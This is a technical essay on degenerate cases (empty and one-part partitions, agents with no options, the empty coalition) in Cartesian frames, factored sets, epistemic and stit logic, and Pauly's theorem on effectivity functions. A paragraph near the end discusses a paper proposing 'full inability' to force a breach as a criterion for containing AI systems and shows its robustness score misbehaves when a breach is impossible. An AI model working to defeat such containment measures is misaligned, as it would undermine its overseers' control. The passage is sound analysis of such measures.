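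We can extend the other definitions to a partition with no parts by defining the product and the team of no frames. The natural choice for each is the frame that leaves others unchanged when combined with them. This is ⊤ for products and 1 for teams, and the two are the same when there are no worlds. An agent without options then fails all four additive and multiplicative definitions, as well as the conditional policies definition. It passes the last pair only because of the escape clause. So five definitions exclude the agent and three include it.

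A comment below the post pointed out the conflict between the first two definitions. Garrabrant replied that it was "annoying to fix" and that he had made W nonempty in the introduction. The proof now uses this assumption to start its induction on the number of parts from one part instead of none. The assumption excludes only models with no possible worlds, which describe nothing that anyone would want to study.

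### The null frame gains an environment

The null frame can still occur when W is nonempty. Ramana Kumar, who was turning the series into machine-checked proofs, noticed that the proof for the multiplicative definitions assumes, without showing it, that two team members each have at least one option. He first suggested treating the case of an empty A separately, then found that it gave a counterexample. For any finite W with more than one world, null observes some partition under the assuming definition but not under the constructive multiplicative one.

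Null's matrix has no columns, so for a partition into two parts, S₁ and S₂, assuming either part removes nothing and gives null again. The product of the two results has no environments. It also has no options, because each option would be a pair of options, one from each result. The product is therefore null, so null satisfies the assuming definition.

The constructive multiplicative definition uses two team members. No worlds appear in null's matrix, so T₁ and T₂ are empty. The bystander frame for an empty set of worlds is ⊤, and a product with ⊤ changes nothing, so both team members are also null.

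The environments of a team C ⊗ D are the morphisms from C to D*, the dual of D. Here these are the morphisms from null to null, since swapping two empty sets has no effect. The only one is a pair of empty functions, which meets the condition about matching worlds vacuously. The team therefore has one environment and no options:

null ⊗ null = 0

The frames 0 and null are not equivalent, so the agent of null does not observe V under this definition. Adding more members gives the same result, since 0 ⊗ null is also 0. With a one-part partition, there is only one member and nothing to combine, so null satisfies the definition. The counterexample therefore needs more than one world.

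The published proof matches every environment of the team with a column of the original matrix. This fails for the null frame, where the empty morphism is an environment of the team but there is no column to match it with.

The frame 0 does not have this problem. When we assume either part, 0 keeps its one environment, because it has no options under which the part could fail to hold. Both members are therefore 0, and 0 ⊗ 0 is also 0, since it has no options and one environment.

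The nonconstructive multiplicative definition also works for null, because it lets us choose the members. Let one member be null and all the others be the bystander 1. Both are powerless outside any set, null because it has no options and the bystander because it has only one. The frame 1 leaves any frame unchanged in a tensor product, so null ⊗ 1 = null. An environment for this team would have to match the bystander's one option with an environment of null, but null has no environments. When both members are null, there is no option to match, so the empty morphism is allowed as an environment.

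The table shows whether an agent without options observes V under each definition, using the versions in the post. The first column uses the extension to partitions without parts. In the other two columns, W is nonempty and V has at least two parts.

| Definition | 0 or null, W empty | 0 | null |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subsets** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Conditional policies** | no | yes | yes |
| **Additive** | no | yes | yes |
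| **Assuming** | no | yes | yes |
| **Multiplicative** | no | yes | yes |
| **Constructive multiplicative** | no | yes | no |
| **Internalising-externalising** | yes, by the escape clause | yes, by the escape clause | yes, by the escape clause |
| **Constructive internalising-externalising** | yes, by the escape clause | yes, by the escape clause | yes, by the escape clause |

Kumar later confirmed that adding the same escape clause to the multiplicative definitions solves the problem. Only the constructive one needs it, because when W is nonempty, every agent without options already satisfies the other multiplicative definition. The current post includes the clause in both internalising-externalising definitions but in neither multiplicative definition, so the claim that all eight are equivalent still has a counterexample.

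Garrabrant's suggestion not to think of null as a real Cartesian frame would also deal with this counterexample. The existing escape clauses would still be necessary, because the round trip also turns 0 into ⊤.

### Duplicate columns and impossible answers

Kumar found other gaps in the proofs that do not involve an agent without options. One is in the proof for the multiplicative definitions, which lists the environments of a team and claims that the list is complete. If a member's matrix has two identical columns, an environment of the team can use one copy for some of the other member's options and the second copy for the rest. The list omits such environments. They lead to the same worlds as environments on the list, so the result still holds, but the proof is invalid as written. With help from Shah, Kumar repaired it by deleting duplicate columns before building the team.

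The other gap concerns answers that never occur. Suppose we add snow as a third answer to the question about the weather, but no combination of option and environment leads to a world with snow. The proof for the internalising-externalising definitions breaks the frame into a product with one factor for each answer that can occur, here rain and sun, but the additive definition requires a factor for every part, including snow. Kumar proposed using ⊤ for the missing factors. The matrix of ⊤ contains no worlds, so the requirement that all its worlds lie in the right part holds vacuously, and including ⊤ leaves the product unchanged.

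### Observing everything with one option

Under all eight definitions, an agent with one option, like the bystander, observes V no matter how many parts V has, even though this looks wrong.

Suppose we give the umbrella agent its options one at a time. If it can only carry the umbrella, it observes all sixteen sets of worlds. If it can also leave the umbrella at home, it observes only ∅ and W. Adding "carry only in rain" changes nothing, because the agent still lacks "carry only in sun". Once it has that policy too, it observes ∅, W, rain and sun. Adding options can therefore reduce or increase what an agent can observe. By contrast, adding options never reduces what an agent can ensure, and removing environments never reduces what it can observe.

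The meteor example shows that the same thing can happen to an agent with several options. With the extra meteor column, the agent who looks outside has this matrix:

| | r (rain) | s (sun) | m (meteor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **always carry** | ur | us | m |
| **never carry** | nr | ns | m |
| **carry only in rain** | ur | ns | m |
| **carry only in sun** | nr | us | m |

This agent observes rain and sun, as it should, but it also observes {m}, the property that the meteor strikes. The agent can copy one option if the meteor strikes and another if it doesn't by choosing the second option. If the meteor strikes, every option leads to m, so the second option has the same result as the first. Garrabrant calls this an odd feature of the example, because the agent doesn't exist in the world it is supposed to observe.

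If we delete the last two rows, the remaining agent can't observe the weather, but it still observes the meteor by the same argument. In general, an agent observes S if every column lies entirely inside or entirely outside S and the agent's choice makes no difference in the columns inside S, so it doesn't need anything like a sensor or a signal.

### Is a powerless bystander all-seeing?

Garrabrant himself raises the objection that a bystander who cannot affect anything counts as observing everything, when it might seem more natural to call it powerless and blind. The agent of ⊥, which picks the world, observes only ∅ and W, though we might expect an all-powerful agent to be all-knowing as well.

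He replies that the theory is about what choices an agent can make, so the nearest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on. Observing is therefore a property of the set of options, not an act such as turning on the weather forecast. This is why the bystander passes the test and the all-powerful agent fails it.

This reply justifies the definition, but not reading "observe" in its ordinary sense. If we model a trained neural network with fixed parameters as an agent with one option, it counts as observing every fact about the world, including facts that never reach its input. This is only because the model gives the network no choices.

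A stricter definition could also require the agent's choice to make a difference somewhere inside S and somewhere outside it. That would exclude the bystander and the meteor while keeping rain and sun. However, the step-by-step construction of plans relies on combining observations. Under Garrabrant's definition, an agent that observes two sets also observes their union and their intersection. Under the stricter one, the agent in the table would observe "rain or meteor" and "sun or meteor" but not their intersection, the meteor.

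In a reply to a reader, Garrabrant suggests a weaker notion that might be closer to intuition. An agent observes S if it would observe S in the original sense after we externalise the question of whether S holds. The all-powerful agent of ⊥ then observes rain, because once the environment decides whether it rains, the agent can prepare one choice for rain and another for sun. The umbrella agent who doesn't look still fails to observe the weather, because it had no control over the weather to externalise. Agents without options satisfy the definition without a special exception, since externalising turns them into ⊤, which observes everything. However, the bystander has no choice to externalise, so it stays unchanged and still observes everything.

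## Partitions with one part: factored sets, knowledge and the logic of choice

In Cartesian frames, a partition of the worlds represents a question, and the one-part partition is a question with only one answer. Other theories use partitions to represent the independent variables that make up a world, the information an agent has, or the choices open to it. In these theories, the one-part partition represents a variable with one value, an agent that can't tell any worlds apart, or an agent with one choice. The definition of a factored set excludes it, models of knowledge allow it, and logicians who study action disagree about what an agent with only one choice can do.

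### Why a factor can't have exactly one part

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) offers factored sets as an alternative to Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which researchers use to infer from statistical data which variables come before others. Pearl's method starts from a given list of variables, whereas Garrabrant starts from a bare set and treats every partition of it as a variable.

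A factorization of a set S is a set B of partitions of S, called factors, that meets two conditions:

- Every factor is nontrivial, where "trivial" means having exactly one part.
- For each way of choosing one part from every factor, exactly one element of S lies in all the chosen parts.

The four umbrella worlds have a factorization with two factors, one for the weather and one for the umbrella. Choosing one part from each factor always leaves exactly one world. For example, the only world with rain and no umbrella is nr. The only other way to split the worlds into two pairs is by whether the umbrella matches the weather, which gives {ur, ns} and {us, nr}. Any two of these three partitions form a factorization. All three together do not, because no world has rain, an umbrella and a mismatch. The only other factorization has a single factor, the partition into single elements, so there are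 four in total.

If the definition allowed one-part partitions, we could add {W} to any of the four factorizations. The second condition would still hold, because {W} has only one part and every world lies in it. Each factorization would then have a second version with {W} as a redundant factor, and the count would rise from four to eight.

Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime for a similar reason. Apart from reordering, 12 is a product of primes in only one way, 2 × 2 × 3, but if 1 were prime, 1 × 2 × 2 × 3 would be another. *Too simple to be simple*, an entry in the online mathematics reference nLab, treats this as a general pattern. A first definition might call n prime if, whenever n = ab, n equals a or b. The number 1 meets this definition. The entry's improved version requires that whenever n is a product of any number of factors, including none, n equals one of them. This excludes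 1, because 1 is the product of no factors, which leaves no factor for it to equal. The one-part partition is like 1 in this way. Combining partitions gives a partition that makes all of their distinctions, so combining none gives the one-part partition, which makes no distinctions.

The rule against using a one-part partition as a factor also matches the rule that a partition can't have an empty part. A one-part partition adds nothing to a product, just as an empty part adds nothing to a union.

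### Sets with no elements, one element and two elements

Garrabrant proves an equivalent form of the second condition. For any choice of one element of S per factor, with repeats allowed, exactly one element of S must share a part, in every factor, with the element chosen for that factor. Each such choice is a function from B to S, so the rules for empty functions settle the smallest cases.

| Elements in S | Partitions of S | No factors | One factor: the partition into single elements |
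|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | one, with no parts | fails, as no element matches | works vacuously |
| **1** | one, with one part | works | not allowed, as it has one part |
| **2** | two | fails, as both elements match | works |

When S is empty, its only partition has no parts. If that partition is the only factor, no function can assign it an element of S, so the condition holds vacuously. If there are no factors, there is one function, the empty one, and the condition fails because S has no element to match it.

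A one-element set, by contrast, has a factorization with no factors. Its only partition has one part, so that partition can't be a factor. The empty function is again the only one to check, and the single element of S matches it because there are no factors to match on. Having no factors fails for the empty set, which has no element to match the empty function, and for a two-element set, where both elements match it and so the match isn't unique.

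The result for the empty set depends on counting a partition with no parts as nontrivial. In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, a listener asked Garrabrant whether "nontrivial" also excluded having no parts. He said it didn't, and added that "the empty set thing is not that critical". But the choice affects one theorem, because the empty set would have no factorization if nontrivial partitions needed at least two parts.

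Garrabrant calls a factorization trivial if it has at most one factor, and proves that every set has exactly one trivial factorization. The trivial factorization of a one-element set has no factors, while that of any other set, including the empty set, has one factor, the partition into single elements. Sets whose size is 0, 1 or a prime have no other factorizations, but a set of six elements has 61 in total and a set of twelve has 13,638,241.

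Informal accounts tend to get the smallest sets slightly wrong. *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* describes the partition into single elements as a factorization of every set, which is false for sets with one element. The talk limits the claim to sets with at least two elements, which makes it true but leaves out the empty set.

### Partitions that are orthogonal to themselves

The history of a partition X is the smallest set of factors that determines which part of X an element is in. With weather and umbrella as the factors, the history of the weather partition contains only the weather, and the history of "the umbrella matches the weather" contains both factors. The one-part partition has an empty history, because we don't need any information to know which part an element is in.

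Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, so a partition is orthogonal to itself only if its history is empty. In a nonempty set, only the one-part partition has an empty history. In the empty set, the partition with no parts has one.

Garrabrant proves that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of each other. For a partition to be independent of itself, the probability p of each part must satisfy p = p², so p is 0 or 1. The one-part partition meets this condition in every distribution, but the weather partition meets it only if rain is certain or sun is certain.

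The same idea applies to conditional orthogonality, which compares two partitions within each part of a third. A partition X is orthogonal to itself given Y exactly when Y separates every pair of elements that X separates. Knowing which part of Y an element is in then tells us which part of X it is in, so X has only one part when restricted to any part of Y.

A one-part factor would also have an empty history. This would contradict the result that, in a nonempty set, the history of a factor consists of that factor alone. The only factor of the empty set, which has no parts, does have an empty history, but Garrabrant's result assumes that S is nonempty.

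In an infinite factored set, a question with two possible answers can look like a one-part partition. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Garrabrant considers infinite strings of zeros and ones, with one factor for each digit, and asks whether a string contains finitely many ones. We can answer this from any infinite tail of the string, even without the first million digits. No digit belongs to all of these tails, so if we define the history as the factors they share, it is empty. The question would then be orthogonal to itself. Garrabrant doesn't adopt this definition, but points out that it fits Kolmogorov's zero-one law, which implies that if the digits are independent, the probability of finitely many ones is either 0 or 1.

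### Knowing as little and as much as possible

Logicians and economists often represent an agent's information as a partition of the possible worlds. The part that contains the actual world, called the agent's cell, consists of the worlds that the agent can't tell apart from the actual one. The agent knows a proposition S, represented as a set of worlds, if every world in its cell is in S.

Suppose the actual world is ur, with rain and an umbrella. An agent that can distinguish only the weather has the cell {ur, nr}, and it knows the four sets that contain both worlds. An agent with the one-part partition has all of W as its cell, so it knows only W. It can't rule out any world, but it knows whatever is true in all of them, such as that it is either raining or sunny. An agent with the partition into single elements has the cell {ur} and knows all eight sets that contain ur, which are all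 the truths in the model. Knowledge in this sense differs from observing in Garrabrant's sense, because an agent with one option observes every question regardless of its information.

An agent whose cell has k of the four worlds knows 2^(4−k) of the sixteen sets. If k were 0, the agent would know all sixteen, but this can't happen when a partition describes the agent's information, because a partition has no empty cells.

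An agent modelled by a partition also cannot be mistaken, because the cell of worlds it considers possible always contains the actual world. To model mistaken agents, theorists use possibility sets instead. The possibility set P(w) contains the worlds the agent considers possible when the actual world is w, and it may leave out w itself. If it is raining but the agent has misread the forecast and considers only us and ns possible, the agent is certain of something false, although its opinions are consistent.

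Now the agent looks outside and sees the rain. If it then deletes every world without rain, it has no worlds left. The empty set is a subset of every S, so the definition implies that the agent knows that it is raining, that it is sunny, and even ∅, the property that no world has. These claims are vacuously true, as was the claim that the agent of ⊤ can ensure everything.

The seriality axiom rules this out. With K for "the agent knows", the axiom is Kφ → ¬K¬φ, which means that an agent that knows φ does not also know its negation. This holds for every φ exactly when P(w) is never empty. If P(w) contains a world, φ can't be both true and false there, so the agent can't know both φ and its negation. If P(w) is empty, the agent knows both. Seriality is weaker than the truth axiom Kφ → φ, which requires w to belong to P(w). The agent with the misread forecast violates only the truth axiom. Once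 it sees the rain, seriality requires it to revise its opinions in some way other than deleting worlds.

Some logicians use empty possibility sets on purpose. *A Simplicial Model for KB4_n* (2021) deals with agents that may die, such as processes that crash in a computer network. It defines "a is dead" as "a knows a contradiction", which means that a's possibility set is empty. A living agent always considers the actual world possible, so it is never mistaken. The language needs no addition to express that another agent knows a is dead. The logic omits seriality, which would make death impossible. *Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (2023) adds a different nonemptiness assumption, that every world has at least one living agent.

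### Seeing to it that something is so

In stit logic, named after "sees to it that", time is a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A history is a complete path through the tree, and several histories may pass through the same moment. At each moment, an agent's choices partition the histories that pass through it. The agent's choice determines only which part contains the actual history.

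Suppose four histories pass through the moment when the umbrella agent decides, one leading to each of the four worlds. The agent's choices are {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. If the weather is a second agent, its choices are {ur, nr} and {us, ns}. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) includes the standard requirement that agents be independent, which means that whichever choice we take from each agent, at least one history belongs to all of those choices. A factorization is stricter, because it requires exactly one such history.

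An agent with one choice never violates independence, because its choice contains every history. *A completeness result for implicit justification stit logic* (2017) uses this in a proof that constructs a model. The proof gives every agent a single choice at two of the model's moments, so independence holds there. The one-part partition is useful here because it makes no difference, which is also why it is unwanted as a factor.

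Stit logicians disagree about what an agent with one choice sees to. Let m be a moment, h a history through it, and Choice(h) the agent's choice that contains h. A statement is settled at m if it is true in every history through m. The two main operators have these truth conditions:

- Under the Chellas operator, the agent sees to φ at m and h if φ is true at m in every history in Choice(h).
- Under the deliberative operator, the agent sees to φ at m and h if φ is true at m in every history in Choice(h), and false at m in at least one history through m.

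The second half of the deliberative definition is the negative condition. Franz von Kutschera and John Horty proposed the deliberative operator in the 1980s, and Horty and Belnap used it to study omission, ability and obligation in *The deliberative stit* (1995).

If the agent has only one choice, Choice(h) contains all the histories through m. Under the Chellas operator, the agent sees to φ exactly when φ is settled. Under the deliberative operator, φ would have to be true in all of these histories and false in at least one of them, so the agent sees to nothing. The table shows how many of the sixteen sets of worlds an agent sees to when the actual history leads to ur.

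| The agent's choices | Chellas operator | Deliberative operator |
|---|---|---|
| **one choice** | 1 | 0 |
| **umbrella or no umbrella** | 4 | 3 |
| **one choice for each history** | 8 | 7 |

The Chellas column matches the numbers for knowledge because the two definitions are the same, except that the agent's choice replaces its information. The deliberative column is always one lower because it leaves out W. Every agent sees to settled truths under the Chellas operator, so an agent with one choice differs from the others only in that it sees to nothing else.

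*Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) describes agency in stit theories as the ability to restrict the possible histories. An agent with one choice doesn't restrict them at all, which favours the deliberative operator. However, Balbiani and colleagues point out that each operator can be defined from the other once the language has a symbol for "settled". An agent sees to φ deliberatively if it sees to φ in the Chellas sense and φ is not settled. It sees to φ in the Chellas sense if it sees to φ deliberatively or φ is settled. The choice of operator therefore affects which inferences about "sees to it that" are valid, but not what a logician can express.

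### What the negative condition costs

The Chellas operator is closed under consequence, meaning that if an agent sees to φ, and φ implies ψ, then the agent sees to ψ. The deliberative operator isn't closed under consequence, because no agent deliberatively sees to a statement that is true in every history, such as 0 = 0. Every statement implies that 0 = 0, so closure would mean that no agent could deliberatively see to anything.

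An agent can even see to "φ and ψ" without seeing to ψ. Suppose it is Tuesday and the agent takes the umbrella. The agent then sees to "the agent has an umbrella and it is Tuesday", since this would have been false if the agent had left the umbrella at home. But the agent doesn't see to it that it is Tuesday. The converse inference is valid, since an agent that sees to φ and sees to ψ also sees to "φ and ψ".

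Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, discusses this loss for an earlier operator by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff, which also has a negative condition but places the choice before the result. Belnap thinks closure ought to fail, because if someone sees to it that an injured man is bandaged, it doesn't follow that they see to it that there is an injured man. Chellas replies that the example is ambiguous. It naturally means that there is an injured man, and someone sees to it that he is bandaged. On this reading, the injury isn't part of what the person sees to, so closure doesn't give the unwanted conclusion.

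This is a good reply to the example, but it doesn't show that closure holds, and Chellas admits he has no strong arguments for it. He finds it natural that someone who sees to two things together sees to each of them. The operator that bears his name is based on one he proposed in 1969, but he is unhappy with it too, because it makes agents responsible for whatever was bound to happen. He concludes that a good logic of agency should keep closure without implying either that agents always see to logical truths or that they never do.

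One way to get such a logic is to apply the exclusion to the agent's partition instead of to φ. An agent would see to φ if φ is true throughout its choice and the agent has at least two choices. In the umbrella example, the counts become 0, 4 and 8. The agent with one choice sees to nothing, and closure holds because the extra condition doesn't mention φ. But an agent that decides only about an umbrella still sees to it that it is Tuesday, the kind of result that made Chellas dissatisfied with his own operator.

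Another problem arises when one agent tries to act through another. Suppose a commander deliberatively sees to it that a soldier deliberatively sees to it that φ. Then in every history in the commander's choice, φ is true throughout the soldier's choice. By independence, the commander's choice shares a history with each of the soldier's choices, so φ is true throughout all of them. φ is therefore settled, and the soldier can't deliberatively see to it.

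So no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something. A legal maxim holds that whoever acts through another acts themselves. The corresponding principle is valid in this logic, but only vacuously when the two agents are different. Chellas called the same result for Belnap and Perloff's operator "astonishing", given that chains of command exist. The result is mostly due to independence. Balbiani and colleagues show that under the Chellas operator, which has no negative condition, one agent can see to it that another sees to φ only when φ is settled. Adding the negative condition rules out the settled cases too.

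### Why the negative condition is weaker than control

The negative condition and the second half of control both concern the possibility that φ is false. But control requires the agent to have an option that ensures φ is false, while the negative condition requires only that φ is false in some history, whether or not the agent brings that about.

For the agent who decides about the umbrella without looking outside, let S be {ur, us, ns}, the property that the agent has an umbrella or it is sunny. By carrying the umbrella, the agent sees to S deliberatively, because S is true in both histories in its choice and false in the history that leads to nr. But the agent doesn't control S, because to make S false it would have to leave the umbrella at home and also make it rain.

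Of the seven sets this agent can ensure, it can see to six deliberatively, all except W, but it controls only two. The negative condition removes only W, which was bound to happen, while requiring control also removes the four sets whose failure depends partly on the weather. An agent with one choice controls nothing and sees to nothing deliberatively, so the two conditions give the same result.

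In stit logic, an agent that controls φ can always see to φ deliberatively. One of its choices makes φ false throughout, and since that choice contains at least one history, the negative condition holds. This argument fails in a Cartesian frame, where an option may have no outcomes. The agent of ⊤ controls every set, but its matrix has no entry in which anything is false. If the negative condition required such an entry, this agent would ensure every set but deliberatively see to none.

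## The coalition with no members and the repair of Pauly's theorem

A Cartesian frame divides the world into an agent and its environment. In a game with several players, any group of players can act as the agent, with the remaining players as its environment. Game theorists call any set of players a coalition, including the empty set. An error involving the empty coalition went unnoticed for about nine years in a theorem that logicians relied on to reason about games.

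### What each coalition can force

A strategic game form consists of a nonempty finite set N of players, a nonempty set of strategies for each player, a nonempty set W of outcomes, and a function o that assigns an outcome to each combination of one strategy per player. It does not include the players' preferences.

A strategy for a coalition C assigns a strategy to each of its members. The coalition can force a set X of outcomes if it has a strategy that puts the outcome in X whatever the other players do:

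∃σ_C ∀σ_rest: o(σ_C, σ_rest) ∈ X

Here σ_C is a strategy for C and σ_rest is a strategy for everyone else. "Force" therefore means the same as "ensure", with the coalition's strategies as options and the other players' strategies as environments. An effectivity function E assigns to each coalition C the collection E(C) of sets that C can force.

Suppose the umbrella agent, who decides without looking outside, is one player and the weather is the other. There are four coalitions:

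| Coalition | Options | Environments | Sets it can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **agent and weather** | 4 | 1 | 15, every set but ∅ |
| **agent** | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **weather** | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **no players** | 1 | 4 | 1, only W |

The empty coalition has one strategy, the empty function, so it can force only what will happen whatever the players do. The grand coalition, which contains all the players, picks the outcome.

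If we add a fifth outcome, snow, which no combination of strategies leads to, the empty coalition can also force the set of the other four. In general, let Z be the set of outcomes that some combination of strategies leads to. The empty coalition can force X exactly when X contains all of Z, so Z is the smallest set it can force.

### Pauly's five conditions

We can also write down an effectivity function without starting from a game, by simply listing some sets for each coalition. The logician Marc Pauly looked for conditions that would identify the lists that come from games. Pauly calls an effectivity function playable if it meets five conditions for all coalitions C and D and all sets X and Y of outcomes:

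- **Outcome monotonicity:** if C can force X, then C can force every set that contains X.
- **Liveness:** C cannot force ∅.
- **Safety:** C can force W.
- **N-maximality:** if the empty coalition cannot force the complement of X, then the grand coalition can force X.
- **Superadditivity:** if C and D have no members in common, C can force X and D can force Y, then C and D together can force X ∩ Y.

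Every game meets these conditions. Outcome monotonicity follows from the definition of forcing. Liveness and safety hold because every player has at least one strategy, so every coalition can act and some outcome always results. N-maximality holds because, if the empty coalition cannot force the complement of X, some combination of strategies leads to an outcome in X, and the grand coalition can play it. Superadditivity holds because the members of C and D can play both coalitions' strategies at once.

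Pauly's theorem (2002) states that the converse is true, so that the playable effectivity functions are exactly those that come from games. It would let logicians prove results about games by reasoning only about lists of sets, which are often easier to handle.

### A player who can force only infinite sets

The converse is false. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (2013), give a counterexample with one player, a, whose outcomes are the natural numbers ℕ:

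- E({a}) contains every infinite set of numbers.
- E(∅) contains every cofinite set, meaning every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers.

This effectivity function is playable:

- **Outcome monotonicity** holds because adding numbers to an infinite set leaves it infinite, and adding numbers to a cofinite set leaves it cofinite.
- **Liveness** holds because ∅ is neither infinite nor cofinite.
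- **Safety** holds because ℕ is both.
- **N-maximality** holds because if the complement of X is not cofinite, X is not finite, so the player can force it.
- **Superadditivity** has two cases. The empty coalition can join the player, and an infinite set stays infinite when we remove finitely many numbers from it. The empty coalition can also join itself, and the intersection of two cofinite sets is cofinite.

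But no game has this effectivity function. In a game with one player, each strategy leads to a single number n, so the player can force {n}, which is finite. The empty coalition also leads to a contradiction. For every n, the set of all numbers except n is cofinite, so the empty coalition can force the outcome not to be n. The outcome would then have to differ from every number, which is impossible because the outcome is itself a number.

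In a real game, there is a smallest set of outcomes that the empty coalition can force. There is no smallest cofinite set, because removing one more number from a cofinite set always leaves another cofinite set. The five conditions don't explicitly require a smallest set, and whether they imply one depends on how many outcomes there are.

The empty coalition is disjoint from itself, so by superadditivity, if it can force X and Y, it can force X ∩ Y. By repetition, the same holds for any finite number of sets. If there are finitely many outcomes, E(∅) contains finitely many sets, so their intersection is also in E(∅) and is its smallest set. If there are infinitely many outcomes, E(∅) may contain infinitely many sets, and superadditivity doesn't guarantee that the intersection of all of them is in E(∅). The counterexample therefore needs infinitely many outcomes as well as the empty coalition.

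A game does combine them all at once, because the empty coalition has only one strategy and must use it to force all its sets. A coalition with more strategies can force different sets with different strategies. Suppose two players each name a finite set of natural numbers, and the outcome is the smallest number that neither names. A player rules out only the numbers they name, so each player can force exactly the cofinite sets, and none of these is smallest. A one-member coalition can therefore have a collection of forceable sets that the empty coalition cannot. Goranko and colleagues include this game's effectivity function among their examples.

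### Where the proof goes wrong

Pauly proves the converse by building a game from a playable effectivity function. For every coalition they belong to, each player chooses one set that the coalition can force. All the players start in one group, and a group splits whenever its members have chosen different sets for it. Once the members of each group agree on a set, the outcome must lie in the intersection of these sets, which is nonempty by superadditivity and liveness.

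This intersection may contain several outcomes. Each player therefore also chooses a number and a selector, which picks one element from any nonempty set. The sum of the numbers determines whose selector picks the outcome.

Suppose X is in E(C). In the proof, C forces X in this game by having every member choose X for each coalition that contains all of C. No split can then separate the members of C, so they end up in one group. That group's set is X, and the outcome lies in X.

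If C is empty, every member of C vacuously chooses X, and C lies inside one of the groups because the empty set lies inside all of them. But it doesn't follow that any group has chosen X. In the counterexample, the empty coalition is supposed to be able to force the outcome not to be 1, but the player can choose ℕ and a selector that picks 1 from it, which makes the outcome 1.

The proof also fails for the grand coalition, because it derives that case from the case of the empty coalition. If all the players choose W for every coalition and use a selector that picks x from W, the outcome is x. The grand coalition can therefore force {x} in the game, even if the original effectivity function doesn't allow it. The proof is correct for all other coalitions.

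Pauly's construction can fail even when there are finitely many outcomes, although the theorem is true in that case. Suppose there is one player, the outcomes are x and y, and the empty coalition and the player can each force {x} and {x, y} but nothing else. This effectivity function comes from a game in which y never occurs. In Pauly's construction, however, the player can make y occur by choosing {x, y} and a selector that picks y. Checking small examples could therefore have revealed the gap in the proof, but not a counterexample to the theorem.

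### Truly playable effectivity functions

Goranko and colleagues repair the theorem by adding a condition. An effectivity function is truly playable if it is playable and every set in E(∅) contains a minimal one, meaning a set in E(∅) with no smaller set from E(∅) inside it. They prove that for a playable function, each of these is equivalent to the added condition:

- E(∅) has at least one minimal set.
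- E(∅) consists of one set and everything that contains it.
- Whenever the grand coalition can force X, it can force {x} for some x in X.

The corrected theorem states that an effectivity function comes from a strategic game if and only if it is truly playable. Most of Pauly's construction remains, but selectors may now pick only outcomes that the grand coalition can force exactly. In the example with x and y, this rules out y. In the example with the natural numbers, it rules out every number, so there are no selectors and the construction doesn't produce a game.

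The last condition in the list also suggests that the excluded effectivity functions describe situations the players don't fully control. In a game, the outcome is determined once every player has chosen a strategy, but in the counterexample infinitely many outcomes remain possible even then, so something other than the players must settle which one occurs.

Goranko and colleagues show that adding one more player, the decider, is always enough to turn a playable effectivity function into a game. For the counterexample, player a names an infinite set and the decider names a number. The outcome is the decider's number if it belongs to the set, and the smallest number in the set otherwise. Player a can then force exactly the infinite sets, as before. In general, every nonempty coalition of the original players keeps its powers, and only the empty coalition loses some. In this example, it loses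 the power to rule out finite sets of numbers.

### What the error affected

Pauly's theorem supports Coalition Logic, a language for describing what groups can achieve. The formula [C]φ means that C can force φ to be true in the next state. Its axioms restate the five conditions. N-maximality, for example, becomes ¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ.

These axioms need no change. If a formula of Coalition Logic is false somewhere in a playable model, it is also false somewhere in a playable model with finitely many states. Every playable effectivity function on a finite set is truly playable, so this finite model comes from games. The formulas true in all playable models are therefore exactly those true in all games. Goranko and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Alternating-time Temporal Logic, which extends the language to goals over time.

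The error doesn't affect Coalition Logic because the logic can't express the difference, though a language with infinitely long formulas can. In the counterexample, the player can force "the outcome is 0, or 1, or 2, and so on", but there is no n for which the player can force "the outcome is n". Goranko and colleagues also express the difference with finite formulas by adding an operator ⟨O⟩φ, which means that φ is true in some outcome that the grand coalition can force exactly, and an axiom that makes it equivalent to [N]φ.

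The flaw in Pauly's theorem did affect results about infinite sets of formulas. In *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic*, Litak, Pattinson and colleagues (2018) withdraw their 2012 conference paper's claim that Coalition Logic is strongly one-step complete. Strong one-step completeness means that any set of statements about what coalitions can force in one step, even an infinite set, describes some game as long as it is consistent with the logic's rules. Playable effectivity functions have this property, and Pauly's theorem seemed to show that games do too.

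The counterexample shows that compactness fails for games. For each number n, take the statement that the empty coalition can force the outcome not to be n. Any finite set of these statements is true of a game that always ends in some other number, but no game satisfies all of them. Litak and colleagues point out that no finite axiom about a single step can express the missing condition.

A second counterexample uses a non-principal ultrafilter, which is a collection of subsets of an infinite set. For each subset, the collection contains either it or its complement, but not both. The collection is also closed under supersets and under intersections of two sets, and it contains no finite set. If every coalition can force exactly the sets in this collection, the effectivity function is playable. The empty coalition can then settle every yes-or-no question about the outcome, but no outcome fits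 all the answers.

*Beyond Ability* (Wang 2026) still states the original theorem for playable effectivity functions without requiring the set of states to be finite, although it cites the work on true playability. The omission doesn't affect the paper's completeness theorem, which concerns playable models. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes 2026) gives the corrected version.

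The empty coalition causes another problem in Wang's paper. Wang defines full inability as being unable to force either φ or its negation, and proposes it as a criterion for containing AI systems. The paper measures robustness by the size of the smallest coalition that can force φ or its negation. Let φ be "a breach occurs". If one agent can force a breach and the outcome isn't already settled, the robustness is 1. If a breach is impossible, the empty coalition can force "no breach occurs", so the robustness is 0, the lowest possible score. The measure therefore makes sense only when φ is not settled, which is what the negative condition in stit logic requires.

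### Games that have ended

The definition of a strategic game form gives every player at least one strategy, but a game of rock-paper-scissors is over once someone has won. If we model the finished game by giving the players no strategies, the grand coalition has no strategy and so, by the definition of forcing, can force nothing. The empty coalition still has its one strategy but faces no environments, so, like the agent of ⊤, it can force every set. Adding players to the empty coalition therefore removes all its power.

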